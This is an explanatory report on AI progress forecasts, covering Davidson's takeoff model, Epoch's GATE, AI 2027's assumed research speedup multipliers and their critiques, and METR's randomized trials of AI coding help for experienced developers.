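Davidson assumes that human investment will speed up once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential, even if AI isn't doing any research. He assumes this will happen when AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks. After that, the human labor in software research grows about 25% a year, and the labor and equipment in hardware research grow about 17%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

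Davidson fitted growth equations to past data to estimate how much progress research produces. Each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. For hardware, each doubling of cumulative spending yields about five doublings of computing per dollar. If cumulative software research grows 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency grows about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

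The model then repeats a cycle. It multiplies algorithmic efficiency, computing per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the tasks AI can do. The resulting split of tasks between humans and AI determines how much research gets done, and that research produces better algorithms and chips for the next cycle. AI also makes the economy grow faster, which leaves more money for training runs.

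The slower human research effort grows, the more time AI's help saves. As the previous section showed, permanently doubling research effort moves software progress ahead by as long as that effort would have taken to double without AI. If effort grows 25% a year, the lead is about 2.8 years, twice that in the earlier example, where effort grew twice as fast.

### How many of the years came from AI's help

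Davidson's summary compares the dates for three settings.

| Training FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000x | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 (best guess) | 10,000x | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 1,000,000x | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

He attributes about six years of shortening to AI systems that fall short of the milestone, and about two years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run. Together these exceed the net shift in his best guess because other parts of the model delay the date and his milestone is harder than Cotra's.

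Only part of the six years comes from the research speedup multiplier, which covers just software research. The six years also include the effects of AI helping to design chips and growing the economy, which pays for more chips. Davidson doesn't separate the three effects.

Open Philanthropy's summary reports a run with the feedback switched off, which shows its effect most directly, but it gives a length of time and no arrival date. Going from automating 20% of tasks to 100% takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it. Davidson calls this stretch "takeoff", a word that later forecasters use for the period after full automation.

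If full automation arrives in 2044 after a five-year stretch, AI reaches 20% of tasks in about 2039. Without the feedback, that stretch would take twelve years and end in about 2051. The seven-year difference is close to Davidson's own estimate of six. The true difference might be a little larger, because AI also helps somewhat before it reaches 20%.

A toy model in the summary reproduces the ratio between the two lengths. Suppose that progress without AI automates tasks at a constant pace, and that AI's help multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − x), the minimum in the table above. The time from 20% to 100% is then proportional to

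∫ (1 − x) dx, from x = 0.2 to x = 1, which is 0.32

Without AI help, the time required is proportional to 0.8, which is 2.5 times as long as with help. With help, three-quarters of the time passes before AI does 60% of the tasks, while the speedup is still below 2.5x.

Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs and got a median of 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors with the same distribution of training requirements. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045. The often-quoted 2040 comes from the best-guess settings in the interactive version of the model. It is probably earlier than the 2044 in the table because Davidson separately added a feature that lets a less capable AI make up for its smaller training run by thinking longer. He found that this feature brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

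The spread around all these medians is very wide. In the 10,000 runs, full automation had a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 and at least a 10% chance of not arriving before 2100. When Davidson lowered one uncertain input, the median training requirement, from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date fell from 2043 to 2034, a larger shift than AI's help produced.

A smaller effective FLOP gap speeds up the transition from partial to full automation but delays full automation itself if the final requirement stays the same, as Davidson explains in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. AI begins to do a substantial part of the research at 10^32 FLOP with a gap of 10,000, but only at 10^34 with a gap of 100, so people have to do more of the work themselves. In Davidson's experiments with the model, shortening the transition by two years delayed full automation by three.

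### Objections and replies

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside review of Davidson's draft, most seriously criticizes the size of the gap. The reviewer argues that the gap should measure how much harder the hardest valuable task is for AI than the easiest one, but much of Davidson's evidence concerns the range of human skill within one activity, such as playing Go. Other evidence, including the comparisons of brain size, sets only a lower limit, and averaging lower limits doesn't give a good central estimate. The reviewer therefore suspects that the gap is larger than Davidson thought. In Davidson's model, a larger gap would lengthen the transition to full automation but, if the final requirement is held fixed, make full automation arrive earlier.

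The reviewer also objects that the model has no delay between inventing an AI system and using it. The reviewer argues that runaway growth is possible only if such delays shrink toward zero, and that Davidson hadn't argued that they would. Davidson acknowledges the omission in his summary. He expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, because those uses face less regulation and don't have to win over customers, but he lengthened his personal estimate of the passage by about 30% to allow for delays and other work the model leaves out.

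Trent Kannegieter makes a broader case for later dates in his *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He accepts the feedback loop and offers five reasons why it might run more slowly. Only one directly concerns how much extra research labor speeds up research.

That one concerns the penalty for adding researchers in parallel, the exponent λ from the previous section. Davidson set it at 0.7. Kannegieter argues that rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work and that inexperienced investors fund the wrong projects. Lowering λ to 0.1 moves the best-guess date from 2040 to 2045. But 0.1 is extreme, since ten times as many researchers would then speed up progress by only about a quarter.

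Davidson replied that his penalty might be too small, but that the usual evidence exaggerates how large the penalty should be. When spending on a field rises, salaries rise too, so the money pays for fewer extra researchers than it seems to. His growth rates already allow for this because he based them on how fast the research community could expand. The average quality of researchers also falls as a field grows, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI without lowering their quality. Another reader of the review pointed out that the penalty shouldn't apply at all to serial acceleration, where AI makes each researcher faster.

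Kannegieter also thinks Davidson assumes economic growth that is too fast. If AI that was expected to double output raised it by only 50%, there would be less money for chips and research. Davidson agreed that his growth assumptions were unrealistic, but he doubted that they changed the forecast date much, because the share of output that goes into AI matters more than total output. A delay in investors recognizing AI's economic potential would matter more.

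The other three objections concern the supply of inputs or the training requirement:

- **Data.** AI-generated text could degrade the internet data that models learn from, and copyright suits could restrict its use. Davidson answered that data made by AI might turn out better than random internet text, though he agreed that data could be a problem.
- **Abstract reasoning.** Kannegieter saw no evidence that the language models of 2023 could reason abstractly, and doubted that more computing alone would fix this. Davidson expected the weakness to shrink as models grew, but accepted that new algorithms, for example for memory, might be necessary and could cause a long delay.
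- **Taiwan.** A Chinese invasion could halt production at TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, and set progress back by an estimated 20 months. Davidson's reply didn't address this.

Later experience has weakened general arguments based on the limits of current methods. In AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo wrote that AI had overcome one supposed limit after another for a decade. He still took two limits seriously: AI's need for far more data than people need, and its difficulty continuing to learn after training.

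Some criticism pointed toward earlier dates. The reviewer of the draft thought a new method of prompting or training might bring full automation within the decade, in a jump that smooth growth equations can't represent. The reviewer also noted that some better algorithms help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improved relative to an older design as computing grew. The reviewer calculated that a model treating this kind of advance as a fixed gain could understate it by a factor of about 150 between the training runs of the time and 10^36 FLOP.

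Nobody had tested the whole model against history either. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 and comparing its forecast for the next ten years with what happened, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably chosen some of its inputs to fit that period.

### GATE

Epoch AI built a successor, described in *GATE* (2025), that puts AI development inside a fuller model of the economy. It borrows Davidson's effective FLOP gap and states the link between computing and automation as an explicit formula. Between the two ends of the gap,

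share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

where f₀ is the share already automated at the start, C is effective compute adjusted for how long the AI can think, C₀ is the level at which automation begins to rise, and T is the level needed for full automation. If C₀ is 10^32 and T is 10^36, an AI at 10^34 can do half of the tasks that weren't automated at the start.

AI Futures Project groups GATE with Davidson's model, as if both split AI research into tasks and counted the labor that AI supplies. GATE does this only for the economy as a whole. Its equation for software research has the familiar form with diminishing returns, but the input is money:

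growth rate of software = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here I is investment in software research, θ sets how productive research is, and φ corresponds to β in the previous section. Epoch AI's modelers chose total investment so that they wouldn't have to track human and AI researchers separately. AI still accelerates its own development, because automation makes the economy richer, which increases investment in research and chips. But GATE has no multiplier for how much AI help speeds up research. A user who thinks human researchers will remain a bottleneck can represent that only by lowering λ.

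GATE also changes how investment responds to progress. Davidson assumed a moment when investors wake up to AI's value, while GATE calculates the spending that an ideal planner would choose to maximize the value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance what AI will be worth. Real investors don't, and according to the paper, their uncertainty would probably make investment and automation more gradual, so the basic version may give dates that are too early. The model also includes costs that rise steeply when chip production expands too fast, which make its dates later.

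According to AI Futures Project, full automation arrives in 2034 with GATE's median parameters. That is six years earlier than the 2040 from Davidson's model, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI's help with research, because the two models also differ in their starting data, their training requirements and how they set investment.

### The same model with newer data

AI Futures Project also reports that updating Davidson's model with newer data moves its median from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than he expected. This shift of roughly a decade is larger than the six years that Davidson credited to AI's help. It comes entirely from the updated inputs, since the assumptions about how much AI speeds up research at each level of automation stayed the same.

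Davidson knew that one of these inputs was cautious. He followed Cotra in assuming that the algorithms relevant to full automation would double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring the date two to five years closer. *GATE* cites studies that estimate a doubling time of 9 to 16 months. A tenfold gain takes a little over three years if efficiency doubles every year, compared with more than eight years at Davidson's rate.

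The feedback loop amplifies the effect of the new data, because faster growth in effective compute gets AI to the 20% mark sooner, so its help with research starts sooner too. The newer data may also already include some of AI's help. In December 2025, AI Futures Project thought AI was probably accelerating research to some degree but said the size of the effect was unclear.

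## What speedups did AI 2027 assume in April 2025?

AI 2027 assumed that AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by about 10% in early 2025, and would make it five to nine times as fast by the time the Superhuman Coder (SC) arrived. The assumed rise between those points moved the time horizon model's dates roughly one and a half to three years earlier. The forecasters based these assumptions on a few small surveys and their own judgment, with very little measurement. METR had not yet published its first trial of AI coding help.

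Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic of Harvard and forecasters at the company FutureSearch built two models of when SC would arrive. In both, they estimated how many months of progress remained at the 2024 pace, then reduced that number to account for AI's growing help with research.

### Time horizon extension

The simpler model extends METR's time horizon trend from 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed with 80% reliability. Lifland's central guess was that SC would require a time horizon of ten years of working time, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but chose a higher figure because METR's tasks are tidier and the people whose completion times set the task lengths weren't top experts. Jurkovic's central guess for the requirement was six weeks.

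Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes about 16 doublings. The forecasters estimated 4.5 months per doubling, which gives 73 months if the pace holds. Lifland's version of the AI 2027 forecast gave a 45% chance to that steady trend and another 45% to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that trend, the 16 doublings take 37 months. The remaining 10% went to a trend that slows down.

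Lifland then added four months for making the AI as cheap and fast as SC requires, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. Finally, he applied the multiplier to shorten the total.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other model because it deals explicitly with the differences between benchmark tasks and real work. That model begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks such as speeding up code or training a small model. The forecasters counted a score of 1.5 as mastery, about what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

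An AI that had mastered RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder (SC), so AI 2027 lists what it would lack and gives guesses for how long each gap would take to close. These are Lifland's medians.

| Remaining gap | Months at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks reliably | 18 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 |
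| Learning the company's own specialized work | 1.7 |
| Reaching SC's speed and cost | 6.9 |
| Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 |
| Total | 42.5 |

Jurkovic's medians add up to about 33 months and FutureSearch's to about 75, which explains much of the difference between their dates. The multiplier shortens the total in this model too. With Lifland's central values, it cuts 42.5 months of work at the 2024 pace to about 22 months.

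### The multipliers and where they came from

Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and that AI able to master RE-Bench would make it 5% to 60% faster. Lifland roughly agreed. For the RE-Bench stage, they gave the example of a 50% gain in researchers' productivity, which they thought might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15% because researchers would have to wait for computing power. Under Greenblatt's rule, the same gain would speed up progress by 25%, so this part of AI 2027 was fairly cautious.

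The multipliers then rose steeply. The table combines the early-2025 guess with the dates and values in the scenario and its takeoff forecast.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Research speedup multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Early 2025 | 1.03–1.3 |
| Before SC | End of 2026 | 1.9 |
| Superhuman Coder | March 2027 | 5 |
| Between SC and SAR | Mid-2027 | 10 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | 25 |
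| AI vastly better than the best human researchers | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 5x speedup for a superhuman coder (SC) by asking what a company could do if coding took almost no time. It could give its most urgent project all the experiment compute for a while, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5x to 3x). It could redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale (1.2x to 2x) and catch bugs before they ruined a run (1.2x to 2x). It could also run more elaborate experiments (1.1x to 1.5x). Copies of one AI share blind spots, though, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth.

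Multiplied together, these guesses come to 5.8x. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5x, partly because the same method gave 417x for a SAR, which they found too high to believe. The 417x result is also a reason to doubt the 5x estimate, although including any help the SC might give with choosing experiments, which their breakdown left out, would raise it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used surveys to estimate the speedup from the SAR. In informal polls, they had asked researchers how much slower their work would be with a tenth of their computing power. From the answers, they estimated that people working 30 times as fast on the same computers would make progress 7 times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then reduced the result to 26x for lack of diversity. A different survey, of five current or former AI company employees,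 led to 24x. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which is based on answers from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The timelines forecast used its own multipliers for how much a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up AI research. Lifland's median was 8.5, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's was 5.5, with a range from 2 to 20.

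### The rule for the years in between

The forecasters had a multiplier for the present and one for SC, and needed values for everything between. They used the exponential path from the six-year example, with their own endpoints:

m(p) = m₀ × (m_SC / m₀)^p

Here m₀ is today's multiplier, m_SC is the multiplier at SC, and p is again the fraction of the work done. They measured the work in months at the 2024 pace. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each month at that pace, then finishing half the work also covers half the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute between today and SC. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the logarithm of the multiplier is then also halfway between its values today and at SC.

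With a multiplier of 1.1 at the time of the forecast and 8.5 at the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, the halfway value is the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The forecasters had meant to subtract 1 from each multiplier before taking the mean and add it back afterwards, which would have given 1.87, but their code contained an error.

AI 2027 assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from computing power. If automation makes algorithmic progress m times as fast and computing power keeps growing at its 2024 pace, overall progress is (1 + m)/2 times as fast as in 2024. AI would then be improving about twice as fast as in 2024 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder (SC), and nearly five times as fast at SC.

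In the simulation, the forecasters also halved the growth of computing power from 2029, because companies might not be able to keep raising their spending so quickly. From about 2028, they halved the human contribution to algorithmic progress. An algorithmic pace of 3 would then fall to 1.5 if AI multiplies what people do, or to 2.5 if AI's work adds to theirs. The forecasters used the geometric mean, about 1.9.

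### From the multipliers to the dates

At Lifland's median settings, AI Futures Project later reported that the time horizon model predicts a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if the trend is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. Removing the speedup multiplier from the model shows roughly how much it affects the forecast.

| | Superexponential trend | Steady trend |
|---|---|---|
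| Work remaining in March 2025, at the 2024 pace | 41 months | 77 months |
| SC date if the 2024 pace continued | Mid-2028 | Mid-2031 |
| SC date with the multiplier | January 2027 | September 2028 |

The exact multiplier at SC makes little difference. Replacing Lifland's 8.5 with Jurkovic's 5.5 adds only about three months on the superexponential trend.

These dates use one central value for each input. The full simulations gave Lifland a median of August 2027 for the time horizon model and December 2028 for benchmarks and gaps. The second date is so late partly because the ranges are skewed. Each gap could be several times longer than its median, which makes the median of the total longer than the sum of the individual medians.

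The forecasters' own views were later still. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year to their model's result because governments might intervene, a company might suffer a setback, or the companies might not make a superhuman coder their first priority. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

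The scenario nevertheless put the superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. According to the timelines forecast, 2027 was among the most likely single years in every model. The median can still be later than the most likely year when the range has a long tail of late dates.

Lifland first corrected the models in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The time horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other model's from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns, added 13 months to the first model's median and eight months to the second's.

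### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the models came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argued that the models' basic structure was hard to justify, that parts of the write-up misdescribed the code, and that the forecasters had barely checked the models against data.

Much of the argument concerns the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 wherever it starts. Even an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would become a superhuman coder by then. titotal also objected that the forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10%, although it was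 one of the most influential numbers in the model.

Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting point that far should also change the probability of superexponential growth. The argument for superexponential growth is strongest at long horizons, because an AI that can already plan a century of work should need few new skills to plan ten centuries. His May revision made the superexponential trend more likely as horizons grow, and added uncertainty to the 10% figure. titotal had written most of the critique before seeing that version, but thought most of the objections still applied.

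The lack of checks against past data matters just as much for the "intermediate speedups", the forecasters' name for AI's help on the way to SC. titotal notes that these make the estimated wait much shorter, and that even the "exponential" version of the forecast stops being exponential once the model includes them. With a multiplier of 1.1 in March 2025 and 8.5 at SC, running the coded rule backward gives a multiplier of exactly 1 only two to four months before March 2025, and implies that AI was slowing research down before then. But the forecasters' 1.1 was supposed to describe the effect of tools that had been in use since 2022. The rule can be defended as a description of the future only, but then it has no support from past data, and it makes AI's contribution start growing much faster just as the forecast begins. The rule the forecasters intended doesn't imply a past slowdown, because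 the multiplier's excess over 1 shrinks exponentially going back in time, so the multiplier never falls below 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised to fix most of the mistakes. They maintained that the critique didn't overturn their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder (SC) might well arrive by 2027. They gave no detailed answer on intermediate speedups, saying they hadn't had time to study that part of the critique, which mostly concerned the original version of the model.

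*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting model should have to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. This is a fair defense of a curve that fits the past only loosely, but a weaker one of the speedup rule, which the forecasters hadn't fitted to past data at all.

### How the scenario compared with events

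AI Futures Project graded the dated predictions in AI 2027, its own scenario, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It calculated a pace for each measure, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means that events took twice as long as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%. The average across individual predictions was 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category.

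AI 2027's predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. METR's time horizons grew at 104% of the pace forecast by a corrected version of the model, but at 66% of the pace shown in AI 2027's original graph, which contained an error.

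By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may come from changes in the grading, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo thought that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

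In both gradings, research uplift scored far below the other measures, at 17% in February. The blog Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and at first reported that it was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The blogger corrected the post after Kokotajlo and Lifland objected in the comments. Lifland's description of the pace as "17% slower" than predicted is also confusing, since a pace 17% slower would score 83%.

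Kokotajlo explained that uplift had risen about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. The forecasters wrote AI 2027 before seeing METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which developers took longer when they could use AI. They later lowered their estimate for early 2025. By February 2026, the AI Futures Project thought uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year.

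An example with invented numbers shows how this produces such a low score. Suppose the forecasters believed the multiplier was 1.10 in April 2025 and predicted it would rise by 0.012 a month, to 1.22 in February 2026. They then decide that it was really 1.00 in April and rose at the predicted rate, to 1.12. The scenario had the multiplier reaching 1.12 after about 1.7 months, so the ten months count as only 1.7 months of progress, which gives a score of 17%.

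If 17% were the true speed, uplift would take more than ten years from February 2026 to reach the level the scenario predicted for March 2027. If the line just started too low, uplift would reach that level about eight months late. The score is consistent with both cases because it compares a revised estimate of the present with an unrevised estimate of the past.

AI 2027 still set the multiplier too high in April 2025, by its authors' later judgment. The claim of a similar slope is also not much more certain than the score, since Lifland acknowledges that nobody can observe uplift directly and that the values are educated guesses.

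The better scores for overall pace are weak evidence about the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.1 and algorithms supplying half of progress, AI's help makes the overall pace only 5% faster. Revenue, data centers and time horizons could therefore have stayed close to the scenario through 2025 even if AI had given researchers no help.

The scenario's 1.9x multiplier at the end of 2026 is a more demanding test, because under Greenblatt's rule it requires a labor uplift of about 3.2x. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7x labor uplift, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.3x. Labor uplift would have had to nearly double from that estimate by the end of December to match the scenario.

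## What have trials and observational studies of AI coding help measured?

Three months after AI 2027 came out, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up with newer tools, AI seemed to save a little time, but enough developers refused to work without it that METR considers the estimated saving unreliable and probably too low. Economists who tracked much larger groups found in 2026 that AI increased the amount of code people wrote far more than the amount of software they finished.

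### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, or saved changes to its code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

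Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

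People using AI may write wordier code or split their work into more pieces, so a count of lines or finished tasks can rise without any gain in productivity. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly assigning which ones allowed AI, then measuring how long each task took.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, but by chance the coin flips had assigned AI to slightly harder tasks. The developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 minutes for the others. The researchers therefore fitted an equation that allows for difficulty:

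log(time taken) = a + b × AI + d × log(time forecast without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and a, b and d are constants estimated from the data. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is e^b, which was estimated at 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing 1 by that ratio gives the speed with AI relative to the speed without it, which is 0.84x, with an interval from 0.72x to 0.98x.

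The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, although it had slowed them down. The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts METR surveyed predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. A 20% cut in time means working 1.25 times as fast, so the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

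The participants' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings. But they were wrong about its average effect, and hours of experience during the trial barely changed their minds.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

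Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One is the overoptimism itself, which may have led developers to keep using AI where it cost them time. The other four concern how little AI could add to what they already knew:

- **Familiarity.** AI slowed developers more on kinds of task in which they rated themselves expert. One who was using a feature of the Git version-control system for the first time estimated that AI had saved him three hours. Another thought no agent could beat him on a specialized part of the code that he maintained himself.
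- **Large codebases.** Agents sometimes made unwanted changes in other parts of the code, which developers then had to find and remove.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them read every line of AI-written code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** A developer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depend on it. The AI had no access to such knowledge, and developers found it hard to write down.

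The researchers also labeled screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the AI (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). They also spent somewhat more time idle.

One participant, who maintains a JavaScript reimplementation of much of a web browser, described how such delays added up. He worked through 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI. When he asked the agent for new tests, it repeatedly missed conventions that dozens of existing tests followed, so he corrected it, refined his instructions and tried again. Sometimes it produced three or four good tests in a row and then went wrong so badly that he had to start a new session. On tasks without AI, he simply wrote code he knew well. He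 found repetitive work more engaging with AI, but after reviewing his notes he didn't think it had been faster. He doubted that inexperience with the tools explained much of the slowdown, and he expected larger gains from running several agents in parallel, which the trial wasn't set up to measure.

The data mostly support him on inexperience. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them about as much as the rest, and developers didn't improve noticeably over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI, which could mean that long practice helps, but one person is very little evidence.

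Another possibility is that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Kwa's 1.83x estimate of extra code comes from only ten developers, with a range from 1.22x to 2.57x. If the extra code was useful, the trial understates how much AI helped. However, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

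Several other checks supported the slowdown. Developers broke the ban on AI in only three of the 54 no-AI recordings that METR labeled. Screen recordings showed about the same slowdown as the times developers reported. Some tasks hadn't yet been through code review, but the slowdown was still 14% to 23% even under extreme assumptions about how much extra work review would have caused. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but the study had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval comes close to zero effect.

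### Why earlier trials found speedups

Becker and colleagues compare their result with several earlier ones, nearly all of which were positive. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types, Sida Peng and colleagues found that developers finished 56% faster. If "faster" means less time, as it does in METR's comparison, that is a speedup of 2.3x. Elise Paradis and colleagues measured a 21% gain at Google in 2024, or about 1.3x on the same reading. In field experiments at three companies, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that developers with Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review.

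The tasks, the people and the choice of measure are more likely than the tools to explain the difference between the earlier results and METR's. The earlier studies that reported their model used one no more capable than GPT-4, which was well behind the Claude models in METR's trial.

The developers in Peng's study wrote a very simple web server from scratch and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. They didn't have to fit it into existing code, follow unwritten conventions or satisfy a demanding reviewer. The AI models' training data probably also included many similar programs. The Google trial used a set task too. The developers in Cui's study did their ordinary work, which is more realistic, but the experimenters counted pull requests without fixing in advance what each should contain. A developer could therefore look more productive by splitting the same work into more pull requests.

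AI helps people more when they would otherwise have to look things up, so its benefit depends on experience. Several studies, including Peng's, found larger gains among less experienced workers. Most of the developers in METR's trial were near the other extreme, since few people know a large codebase as well as someone who has worked on it for five years. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI might already have given large speedups in early 2025.

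### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had spread quickly between the two trials. METR (2026) estimated the effects separately for returning and new developers.

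| Group | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speedups were larger, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most were the most likely to be missing from the study.

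More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

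An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that Ana, the engineer from the earlier examples, has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 14.6 with it, so her true speedup is 1.37x. If she keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial measures no speedup.

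METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. It believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

Selection biases the result downward only if developers are right about which tasks AI helps with. Similar developers in the first trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down, which gives some reason to doubt their judgment. They did, however, rank their tasks fairly well by how much AI would help, and the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) found a similar pattern in the follow-up data. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD reports that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast savings of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The missing tasks probably had larger speedups, though perhaps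 not as large as the developers thought.

TFD also roughly estimated the effect of including the missing half. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by 6%, a 1.06x speedup. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with the largest forecast savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one AI had helped most, whose time fell by 25%. Under these assumptions, AI would cut task time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup. The estimate uses only effects that appear in the sample, so it could still be far too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without.

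Parallel agents also made the reported times less reliable, since some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

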